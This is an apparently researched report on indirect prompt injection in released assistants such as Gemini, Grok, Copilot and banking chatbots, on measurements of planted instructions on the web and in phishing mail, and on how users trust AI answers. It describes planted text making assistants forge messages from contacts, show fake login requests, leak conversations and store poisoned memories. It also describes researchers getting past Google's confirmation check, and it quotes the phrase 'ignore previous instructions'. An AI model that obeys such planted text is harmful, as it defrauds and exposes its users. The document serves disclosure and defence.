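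The ratings combine the harm an attack could do with its "likelihood", which here means how easy the attack is to attempt. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for the equipment, skill, knowledge, preparation time, opportunity and user involvement that the attack requires. An attack that takes a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address, less than a day's work and a common question from the user scores 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The score doesn't take into account how often Gemini followed the attacker's instructions, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the same attack, notes that a question about the calendar isn't guaranteed to set it off.

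The second set of ratings is also based on estimates rather than tests. Nassi and colleagues estimated that beating all their proposed defences at once would take an expert in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the filters and months of work. The six resulting scores average 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of them would make the attacks "moderately likely" and raise the six threats now rated "medium" to "high".

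The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and the paper prints the statement Google sent them on 26 June. Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter checks on links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions, all of which reached every user before the paper appeared in August. Google had also rerun the original attacks with many variations and found its defences robust, but it gave no success rates. The statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's released products.

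### A false message from a real contact

Google's fixes dealt with the calendar attack, but other text from strangers still reached Gemini. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on Gemini's voice assistant for Android. The attacker could use any message that triggers a notification on the victim's phone, such as a text, WhatsApp or Slack message. When the victim asked Gemini to read out the notifications, as a driver might, Gemini retrieved the waiting messages, including the attacker's.

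Gemini then read out a message that the named person had never sent. In SafeBreach's example, it announced a WhatsApp message from the victim's manager asking for research documents to be put in an online folder. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because Gemini could take a name from the genuine notifications beside the planted one.

In this attack, the assistant attributes the attacker's words to someone the user knows and reads them in the same voice it uses for real messages. A driver can't look at the screen to check. A false baggage allowance from a travel site is at least presented as coming from the web. SafeBreach expects victims to comply, but it tested only the software, not how people respond.

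SafeBreach also tried to operate the home controls again. Gemini refused every attempt that used the earlier method, so Google's fix worked against the attack it was made for. The researchers then found that the confirmation check relied on a question the user did not perceive. They used this flaw to open the windows and start a Zoom video stream again. They also stored a false name for the user in Gemini's long-term memory and set up a daily task that read the user's recent messages, neither of which the calendar attack had achieved. For the Zoom test, they made their own phone load a stand-in for a trusted website from a local server, so they didn't try that step over the open internet.

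SafeBreach reported the flaws on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published its account in June 2026 but did not include the number of trials behind the successful attacks.

SafeBreach reported a way past Google's defences less than two months after Google's statement, which casts some doubt on the lower risk ratings in the earlier paper. Nassi and colleagues had estimated that beating their full set of defences would take special hardware and months of preparation. SafeBreach describes trial and error and mentions no special hardware, although Google's defences differed from the set in the paper.

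### Payment references in banking apps

Vissers and Van hamme (2026) wrote *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* for Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI assistants. It describes a test on bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers.

An attacker sent a bank customer €0.02 and wrote an instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the banking app's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the attacker's transfer with the other records, and the model followed the instruction. It replied with a false request to log in again, which appeared to come from the bank and could refer to the customer's real transactions.

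The attack could do serious harm even if the assistant could only display replies, because customers who complied would themselves hand over the login details.

Bunq's assistant already had filters, which caught a crude instruction with high confidence but missed one that resembled ordinary transaction data. Blue41 discussed several remedies with the bank, including passing fewer fields to the model and restricting links, and reports that the two companies then confirmed the fix worked. It doesn't say which remedies the bank chose, when the bank made the fix, or how often the attack succeeded.

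In *Banking AI XSS* (2026), Positive Security tested the chatbot of its own business bank, which it doesn't name. An attacker could plant text in a payment reference of up to 140 characters or in a PDF invoice. When the customer asked for the month's transactions, or uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the chatbot repeated part of the planted text in its reply. The bank's web page then ran that part as program code, a long-known flaw called cross-site scripting (XSS).

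The code ran inside the customer's logged-in session. In the demonstration, it looked up the customer's email address and sent it to an outside server. It could also have made other requests to the bank, and the bank's extra login checks would have been the only protection against theft.

The evidence is stronger for the invoice attack than for the transfer attack. In the video of the transfer attack, the customer's question repeats some of the planted instructions, because the researchers were wary of sending many suspicious payments through a live bank. They showed that payment references reach the model and that the page would run the code, but not that the references alone were enough to make the attack work.

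Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank first mistook it for one that could affect only the person typing, but announced a fix on 15 July. In a quick retest, the page displayed the code as harmless text. The repair was fast because it changed only how the page shows replies, so the chatbot may still follow instructions in a payment reference.

### A web page that made Grok leak a conversation

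In the second bank's case, the stolen data left through the web page. An assistant that can open web addresses can send data out itself, as Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) demonstrated on Grok, xAI's assistant.

In one attack, the user asked Grok to summarise an ordinary-looking web page written by the attacker. Grok retrieved the page along with planted, encrypted instructions, which filters that scan text could not read. It then opened an address on the attacker's server and sent the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had typed in that conversation. Grok did not ask for confirmation or show a warning.

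The leak covered only the current conversation, although Adversa AI's subtitle refers to "chat histories". Leaking one conversation can still be serious, since people discuss their illnesses with chatbots, and the conversation in the demonstration was about health.

Grok's design made three of the four steps in the formula for theft nearly certain. The user chose the page, so Grok was sure to retrieve it. The user's earlier prompts were already in the same context, and Grok could open the attacker's address without asking the user. The remaining step was less certain, because the model might not follow the instructions and copy the private text. Adversa AI acknowledges that a model can refuse and that success varies between products and over time, but it gives no success rate for Grok.

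Adversa AI's lead researcher told The Register that the same theft fails on Gemini's web chat because Gemini's tool for running code can't connect to external websites (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*).

Of the cases here, only Grok's flaw still worked when the researchers published it. Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the next day that the leak continued. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to The Register. Adversa AI withheld the attack text.

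xAI had turned away a similar report before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, from the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a leak in 2024 that began when Grok analysed a malicious image. The attacker received the user's chat messages and internet address. Three volunteers reproduced it, each at the first try, but xAI closed the report on the grounds that the flaw had no practical impact.

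### Copilot, and which Copilot

Two days before the Grok report, the security company Varonis published an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. That name covers both Microsoft 365 Copilot, for organisations, and Copilot Personal, for consumers. Ars Technica placed the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) attributes it to Copilot Personal, and a Microsoft advisory lists the affected product as "Copilot Web".

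To steal data, the attacker could write a request into a link to Copilot's own website, and the user only had to click it. Copilot ran the request as if the user had typed it. It retrieved mail from the user's connected Gmail account, put what it found into a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address. In one test run, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

This isn't indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, because the assistant didn't fetch the attacker's instruction from outside text. But if Copilot had followed instructions in a planted document, the rest of the attack could have worked the same way, using the same access to mail and the same route for sending data out.

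Varonis also found a flaw that did begin with a planted document. An attacker could hide an instruction in a web page, in text that human readers can't see. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot retrieved the whole page, gave a normal-looking summary and saved the instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction would then apply in every later conversation until the user found and deleted it. In one example, the researchers had Copilot treat a known software flaw as posing no risk. Varonis showed that the attack can work, but not how often Copilot saves the instruction or acts on it later.

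Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, knew of no real attacks, and required no action from users. Microsoft's advisory credits three people, only one of them from Varonis, so others may have found the flaw independently.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also found by Varonis, that could expose emails, meeting details and login codes after one click on a link. Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on Embrace The Red, covers flaws in both the business and consumer versions of Copilot, including instructions that persist in memory and a leak through previews of web content. Microsoft has patched those flaws too.

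### GeminiJack and the company search

Of these cases, GeminiJack most resembles the laboratory experiments, because the planted text had to match a search. The security company Noma found it in 2025 in Gemini Enterprise, a Google service that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, calendars and documents.

The attacker could write an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document with hidden instructions. An employee asked something routine, such as "show me our budgets". The service retrieved the planted document because it was about budgets, and the hidden instructions made the service search the company's other data for words such as "confidential" or "salary". The employee received the requested answer and an image whose web address contained the stolen text. The browser sent that text to the attacker's server when it loaded the image.

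A small k limits how many texts a single search can return, but GeminiJack got around this limit because the planted document triggered further searches. The attack could steal any text that the service could search on that employee's behalf, even if the text had nothing to do with budgets.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, Noma told Google about the flaw in May 2025. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* dates both the discovery and the report to June, and says Google confirmed receiving the report in August. By the time Noma published on 8 December, Google had changed how the service works with its search index and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product for developers with the same weakness. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description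 was accurate.

### How often the attacks would work

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the attack works. If an attack works once in 20 attempts, a researcher who tries it 60 times has a 95% chance of filming at least one success, and the video will look the same as one of an attack that never fails. Demonstrations rarely come with counts. The old Grok leak is an exception, since three volunteers reproduced it, but an attack that works only half the time would still succeed three times in a row with a probability of one in eight.

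A low success rate would matter less to an attacker with many targets. At a rate of 5%, someone who sends 10,000 messages would get 500 victims if every recipient asked the question that triggers the attack. A jealous spouse with one target would usually fail, although an invitation that stays on the calendar may get several chances to work. Researchers also know which question to ask their own assistant and when, while a real victim might never ask Gemini to read out the calendar.

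In the Grok and GeminiJack attacks, the user clicked on nothing but still had to ask for a summary or run a search. Reports often call such attacks "zero-click", which can suggest that the victim does nothing. Nassi and colleagues call their attack "1/2-click", reasoning that people check their mail and calendar several times a day anyway.

SafeBreach, Blue41, Adversa AI, Varonis and Noma all sell security products or services, so they gain from alarming findings. Blue41 recommends the kind of monitoring it offers, and Adversa AI reports that its platform stopped a version of the Grok attack on a coding agent. These interests are a reason to doubt the companies' predictions more than the basic facts they report. One such prediction is SafeBreach's suggestion that false messages could target millions of people. Google and Microsoft acknowledged the flaws in their products and fixed them. The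 bunq case is supported only by Blue41's account, and xAI acknowledged Adversa AI's report but did not publicly confirm the details.

The companies had fixed all of these flaws except the one in Grok by the time the researchers published them, so those exact attacks probably no longer work. But the underlying weakness has remained after individual fixes. Researchers used a calendar invitation to make Gemini open a window and, after Google had dealt with that, used a notification to do the same. CoSnitch was the third Copilot flaw that Varonis disclosed in 2026.

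### Which attacks need a phone

Only the notification attack depends on a phone from start to finish. Several of the others target services that people also use from their phones:

| Attack | Where researchers showed it | Role of the phone | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations | Gemini's web and mobile apps, Google Assistant | Needed to open other apps (Android only); the home controls ran through the mobile app | About four months at most |
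| Notifications | Gemini's voice assistant on Android | Receives the planted text and reads out the result | 89 days |
| Bunq transfer | Assistant in the banking app | Displays the false request; the text comes from the bank's records | Not published |
| Second bank | Chatbot on the bank's website | None | 2 days |
| Grok web page | Web chat | None | No fix after 77 days |
| Copilot link and web page | Web version | None | About 8 months |
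| GeminiJack | Cloud service for companies | None | About half a year |

An attack on a cloud assistant may also work when the victim uses the assistant on a phone, but the result can differ because the assistant may have different tools on different devices. Nassi and colleagues note that Gemini may have more tools on Android than on the iPhone or the web. A phone app could therefore be more exposed than the web version the researchers tested, or less exposed if it lacks the tool the attack used to send data out.

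None of these cases involved Apple's new Siri, which reached the public in September 2026, after the last of them. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues warned about another Apple feature, summaries of incoming notifications, but didn't test it. The phone produces these summaries automatically, so a planted message would reach the model without the user asking anything.

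## Measurements of planted instructions on the web and in email

The researchers who attacked released assistants tested the attacks on their own accounts, so their results don't show whether anyone else plants instructions. Several teams have since searched the public web for planted instructions, and an email security company has found them in phishing messages.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

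*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports the most detailed search. It covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They took phrases from published attacks and made variants by swapping in similar words.

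The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials, news articles and program code about prompt injection. The researchers checked the matches by hand, reviewing similarly structured ones as a group, and kept only those that worked as instructions to an AI system. More than half were false alarms, which left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages.

Results from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The researchers searched these services only for pages containing the phrases, so the added results can't show how common such instructions are.

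The 9,676 Common Crawl pages belong to just 285 hosts, because one operator can put the same line on thousands of pages. Site operators wrote 81% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others supplied, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instances, or 2%, were in comments and other contributions from visitors.

The wording was repetitive. The researchers sorted all 15,387 instances into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the instances. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. A filter that recognised the 54 templates would catch nearly everything in this collection. But the collection contains only text that matched a list of known phrases, so instructions in unusual wording would be missing from it.

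About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, mostly in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. The other 30% were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, about a third of these instances were gone. Of the 2,939 they could still find, only 236 were visible to a human reader.

Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction at that time.

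### What the instructions were for

The researchers grouped the instructions by meaning and judged the purpose of each group. One instruction could have several aims, so the numbers overlap.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
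| Replace the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

In the first category, 157 instances contain destructive commands, such as to delete files or databases. Nearly all the rest are only instructions to produce useless output, and some of those appear with a notice forbidding AI companies to train on the site. The owners of those sites use disruption to defend their content against automated copying, but a phone user who wants a summary of the page could still get a string of random numbers.

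Site owners also use planted instructions to detect AI visitors. One job advertisement included an instruction for assistants to begin the application with "I AM A BOT". An applicant who let an assistant write the application and didn't reread it might send that line to the employer.

Reputation manipulation is closer to the deception that a traveller might face. It includes 1,040 instances that promote content or products and 502 demands for a positive review. However, one site accounts for more than a third of the category, because 540 of its pages repeat the same claim that it is the authoritative source.

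Attempted theft was very rare, with only 13 instances. Nine were requests for the developer's instructions, and four were requests for secrets such as access keys. The low number is less reassuring for email, because a thief who wants a particular person's messages has little reason to publish the attack where an archive will record it. Common Crawl can also miss planted text if a site shows it only to AI visitors and shows everyone else an innocent page.

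### Whether models followed them

The researchers tested 100 different instructions, each on a page that contained it, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers read each reply. The last column below leaves out trials in which the model gave no usable answer.

| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Failed | Followed, excluding failures |
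|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The small models' rate on plain text was 8.0% (24 of 300 trials), the highest of any group. Two of the three small models, with 0.8 and 2.6 billion parameters, would fit on a phone.

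The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the page structure about where a sentence came from. Suppose a luggage page includes a line telling AI systems to answer in rhyme, with a style setting that hides the line from readers. A model given the HTML receives both the line and the setting, which suggests that the line is not part of the page's normal content. Converting the page to plain text removes the setting, so the line appears between the baggage allowance and the fees like any other sentence.

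Many trials failed because the HTML or the full response was too long for the model. The researchers warn that a model that can't read a page hasn't resisted the instruction on it. But these failures explain little of the difference, since the rates for these two forms remain far below 3.9% without the failed trials.

Differences in what each form contains could matter more. Plain text can't include an instruction from an HTTP header, and a snapshot of the displayed page may omit hidden text. The models may therefore never have received some of the instructions. If so, the rates would be higher for the instructions they did receive.

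The small models pointed out the planted instruction in their replies in 4.8% of trials, and the commercial models, whose sizes are not public, did so in 25.1%. In six trials, the model pointed out the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

A phone developer has reasons to choose the riskiest combination in this experiment, a small model reading plain text. A small model fits in memory, and plain text takes up less of a limited context than HTML. However, the models only wrote summaries and had no tools, and the experiment did not include the filters of any released assistant.

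### From prevalence to risk

A rough estimate of everyday risk multiplies the share of affected pages by the chance that a model complies. The share comes from Common Crawl alone:

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8.1 pages per million

Using the highest compliance rate, 8%, the chance that a randomly chosen page steers the model is

8.1 per million × 0.08 ≈ 0.65 per million

or about one page in 1.55 million. An assistant that read 20 random pages a day would follow a planted instruction about once in 210 years. Most of the time, the result would be nonsense rather than theft.

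Retrieval picks the pages that best match the question rather than random ones, and an attacker can write a page for a question that many people ask. If a planted page reached the context in 30% of searches for an airline's baggage rules (an invented figure), then at the same 8% compliance rate it would steer 2.4% of those answers, or 24,000 per million. That is about 37,000 times the random-page estimate, even though the attacker has added only one page to the web.

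The success rate can also exceed 8%. Most of the instructions in the test were fixed lines addressed to any AI system that read them, and many were jokes or protests. Laboratory attacks that match their wording to the user's question have succeeded far more often.

The estimate could be too high for questions that nobody has targeted. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which search engines presumably return more often than obscure ones. They were also relatively rare on banking and air travel sites, so a traveller whose assistant reads the airline's own page is probably safer than the average suggests, though this may not hold for a little-known travel blog.

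### Other searches of the web

In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl. The company looked for popular phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged in its document, and had people review the results. The categories resemble those in the larger count. Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that directed them to a page that never finished loading. Some site owners gave harmless guidance, such as asking AI summaries to add relevant context.

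Google labels two groups as malicious: attempts to steal data and attempts to destroy it. It saw a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so we can't tell how frequent such attempts are; a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. Google considered most of the attempts unsophisticated and found no significant use of the advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

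*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". A single page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The report lists 12 other cases, including one that tells an AI agent to send the attacker $5,000 through PayPal and another that promotes a fake version of a betting site. Unit 42 describes such attacks as "actively weaponized", but says it knows of no confirmed success against an AI advertising reviewer in real use.

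It rates an instruction's severity by what would happen if the instruction worked. An instruction for AI systems to delete their database is therefore rated "critical", even if no system is likely to follow it. The most common aim was to make the system produce useless output (28.6% of cases), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

In 37.8% of the placements Unit 42 recorded, the instruction was in plain view. In the Common Crawl study, the researchers could confirm visibility for only 1.5% of all instances. The two percentages describe different samples, because Unit 42 used data from its company's own monitoring, while half of the Common Crawl instances were in HTTP headers.

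The security company Forcepoint reported its findings in the same week as Google. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint, however, found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. People copying text they had seen elsewhere would also explain the repetition.

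These findings can't be added together because they may overlap. Google's search and the larger count used different monthly editions of the same archive. Both that count and Unit 42's cases include an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 and Forcepoint each describe a page, possibly the same one, that tries to send an AI agent to a donation link on the payment service Stripe.

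The attempts at payment fraud matter most for assistants that can make payments. An assistant with access to a payment app could lose the user's money if it followed the PayPal instruction, while one that only summarises the page might mention a strange request in its summary.

### Instructions in phishing emails

Researchers cannot search private mailboxes the way they search the web, so the evidence on planted instructions in email comes mainly from companies that filter email. These companies see only their own customers' messages.

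One of them, Barracuda, reported on 7 October 2026 that it had analysed phishing emails aimed at both a human reader and an AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It contained a password-protected attachment and the password for the reader to open it, along with hidden text that could make an assistant's summary of the inbox present the message as genuine or urgent.

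The two parts could reinforce each other. A traveller might ignore an odd email about a booking, but open it after the phone's assistant lists it among the day's urgent messages. The attacker doesn't need the assistant to send any data out, because the attachment steals the data once the user opens it.

Barracuda also describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false task to the AI summary. The task was for an employee to change a supplier's payment details, which would have sent the company's money to the attacker.

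Mascellino notes that Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. The account doesn't include how often assistants obeyed the instructions, or name any that did. It shows that criminals have begun to write text aimed at AI summaries, which the web searches could not have revealed. Barracuda sells email security, so it has an interest in the threat being taken seriously.

Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that Barracuda counted more than one million phishing emails with added text meant to mislead AI-based security filters. The text was meant to get the emails delivered, and a planted email must also be delivered before an assistant can retrieve it. These emails should not be counted as attacks on assistants, but they show that attackers already work at scale on getting emails past filters.

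The random-page calculation does not apply to email, because the sender chooses which mailbox receives the message, whereas a search has to find a web page. If the user then asks for a summary of new messages, the assistant will probably read the sender's email along with the rest.

### False recommendations and phone numbers

None of these counts include planted pages that contain only false information. A page that lists a scammer's number as an airline's customer service line contains no instruction, so a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will miss it. There is better evidence of real victims for this attack, called knowledge poisoning, than for planted instructions on the web.

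*SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), by the security company ZeroFox, describes one such campaign. Scammers wrote pages as questions, placed them as PDF files on government and university websites, and repeated the same content on forums such as Goodreads. ZeroFox found one file on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive that gave a false number for a travel brand.

These choices help with both parts of the attack. A page that repeats a likely question matches the user's search well, as in the laboratory experiments. The model then treats several copies on respected websites as independent sources that agree. Scammers don't need to break into the AI system or know how it calculates similarity.

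In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave several fraudulent phone numbers for the airline Emirates, with step-by-step booking instructions. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, the summary cited ten sources, all of which scammers had hacked or manipulated. Some appeared to be government and university sites. A user who checked the citations would have found ten pages that supported the false answer. The AI search service Perplexity also gave a number that led to a scam call centre.

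Aurascape's lead researcher stressed that the model was not inventing numbers and did "exactly what it was designed to do".

People have lost money this way. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, records that victims reported financial losses and unauthorised charges after sharing sensitive information. Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports that travellers lost thousands of dollars. Neither source gives the number of victims. Phone users can call from the same screen that shows the answer, so a traveller with a cancelled flight may be speaking to the scammer seconds after asking the question.

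The same method works for recommendations. TechSpot's *PSA* reported in June 2026 that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers. The user pays on the fake site, so the scammer doesn't need a phone call.

To count such pages, researchers need to know which facts are false. For phone numbers, they could compare each number on the web with the company's official list. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a system that has detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa and several large banks. The researchers who built it saw thousands of new malicious posts every day. They also found that archived copies could keep supplying AI systems with false numbers after a website had removed the original. The number of targeted brands doesn't show how often an assistant gave one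 of the false numbers.

Checking the assistants' answers instead is also difficult, because many wrong phone numbers have innocent causes. A number may be out of date or belong to another department. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found a high error rate but did not show that scammers were behind it. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode each gave a number 99% of the time when asked, so they rarely avoided an error by declining to answer.

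The style of a page doesn't show whether it is malicious either. Honest companies also write pages as questions and answers so that AI systems will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. A scammer's copy of an airline's help page can differ from the original only in the phone number.

Companies have treated these reports differently from reports of planted instructions. Google fixed the calendar and notification attacks on Gemini, but according to Globes, it told the researchers that its reward programme for reporting security flaws did not cover misleading AI-generated information. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. The companies whose names the scammers used mostly replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem was not theirs to fix.

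## Studies of whether users notice wrong answers

A user loses money to a false phone number in an AI summary only if they believe it. Reports of people who lost money don't show how many others saw the same number and ignored it. To find out, researchers would need to give people wrong answers and record what they do next. Many studies instead measure related things, such as whether people open the sources or how much they say they trust an answer.

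### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded how people responded to wrong answers in the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave undergraduates 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and asked how sure they were of each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions by text with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, whether it was right or wrong. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against the student's original answer.

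In one experiment, 128 students saw an adviser's answers to five questions but never learned whether their own answers were right. They felt very unsure about the fifth question. On that question, 90% adopted the adviser's answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 89% did if it had been wrong on all four. The researchers calculated that about 39% would have switched by chance. The adviser's false answers to the fifth question were about as persuasive as its true ones.

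Another experiment, with 420 students, made the adviser's task harder. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint stating that answer. The table shows the share of students who switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

| Form of the advice | Students learned the right answer after each question | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
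|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |

The adviser's record made no reliable difference without feedback. Students who received feedback learned to doubt a bad adviser, but a good one misled 67% of them with its first false answer. A planted document can create the same situation by changing one answer from an assistant that is usually right.

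The one-line hint is closer to a short reply on a phone, and it misled far fewer people. But these students already knew the right answer, while a traveller who asks about the baggage allowance usually doesn't. The researchers didn't test hints on questions students felt unsure about.

Knowledge of the subject helps people catch false claims. In the first two experiments, students felt sure about the opening question. When the adviser disagreed with them on that question, it persuaded 84% of them if it argued for the truth and 57% if it argued for a falsehood.

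The students' opinions of the adviser didn't match their behaviour. Students who got no feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more often mistaken than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often on the last question.

The conversations may overstate the danger from planted documents, because the model was trying to persuade the students, while an assistant that repeats a false baggage allowance may simply state it. However, the students who learned the right answer did so within minutes, and a traveller may not learn it until the check-in desk.

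### How often people open the sources

A traveller can spot an error sooner by opening a source and comparing it with the answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports how often people opened a source after a Google search. Pew obtained the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. It then repeated their 68,879 searches and found that 18% produced an AI summary.

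People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with a summary, in 26% of visits compared with 16%.

The 1% figure measures clicks, so it doesn't mean the other 99% believed the summary. Some may not have read it, and others may have checked it with another search. The method could also miss some checks, because it counted a click only if it was the user's next step and led to one of the first three sources.

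People who see summaries may also be asking different questions from those who don't. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for the length and wording of each search and for differences between users. The click rate was still lower when a summary appeared, but they note that observational data can't show that the summaries caused this.

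Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether Google's AI summaries reduce clicks to outside websites. In early 2026, 1,065 people in the US used a desktop Chrome extension for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search when the extension hid it and 0.38 times when it didn't. With the summary hidden, 54% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 72% when it was shown.

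Almost all of the difference came from summaries at the top of the page, which reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Summaries further down made no difference. A ProMarket article about the experiment gives the overall reduction as 39.8% instead of 38%.

An outside page might contradict a planted one, so users who click through to fewer sites have fewer chances to discover that the summary gave the wrong phone number. However, Agarwal and Sen counted visits, not errors that people caught, and someone who clicked might have landed on the scammer's page.

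Phone users may check even less often. Chapekis and colleagues note that Google's desktop page displayed up to three sources beside the summary, while a phone might not display any until the user tapped "Show more". But they describe only the layout, and neither analysis of the Pew data separates phone and computer click rates. Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop users.

People say they are more sceptical of AI summaries than their click rates suggest. In an August 2025 survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 53% of those who had seen such summaries trusted them at least somewhat, but only 6% trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in them. The survey and the browsing records cover different people and months, but if distrust regularly led people to check the cited sources, a click rate near 1% would be surprising.

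### Links that raise trust

Links can affect users who never open them. Li and Aral measured this in spring 2024 with 4,927 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Each participant read answers to nine searches, on subjects from gun control to adult vaccines. The text came from Google's AI summaries, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six ways of presenting it.

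Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score. The researchers also asked how willing participants were to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each presentation with a plain AI answer without links.

| Presentation | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
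|---|---|---|
| With source links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With coloured marks for certainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With ratings from other users | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| As an ordinary search result, not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The links had a small effect on trust, about 1.5% of the range of the 1-to-7 scale. But flawed links raised trust about as much as good ones. For seven of the searches, the researchers prepared a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the links group saw this version for three of the seven. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the flawed version, a difference that could be due to chance.

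People shown links spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, but the click count included clicks on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many opened a source. They spent the most time on their first answer, but even for that answer, Li and Aral found no sign that a bad link reduced trust.

This experiment tested whether people noticed bad sources, not false claims. Two of Google's answers contained errors. One, on fighting inflation, included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending. Li and Aral left the text unchanged and did not test a corrected version, so the ratings can't show whether participants noticed the mistake.

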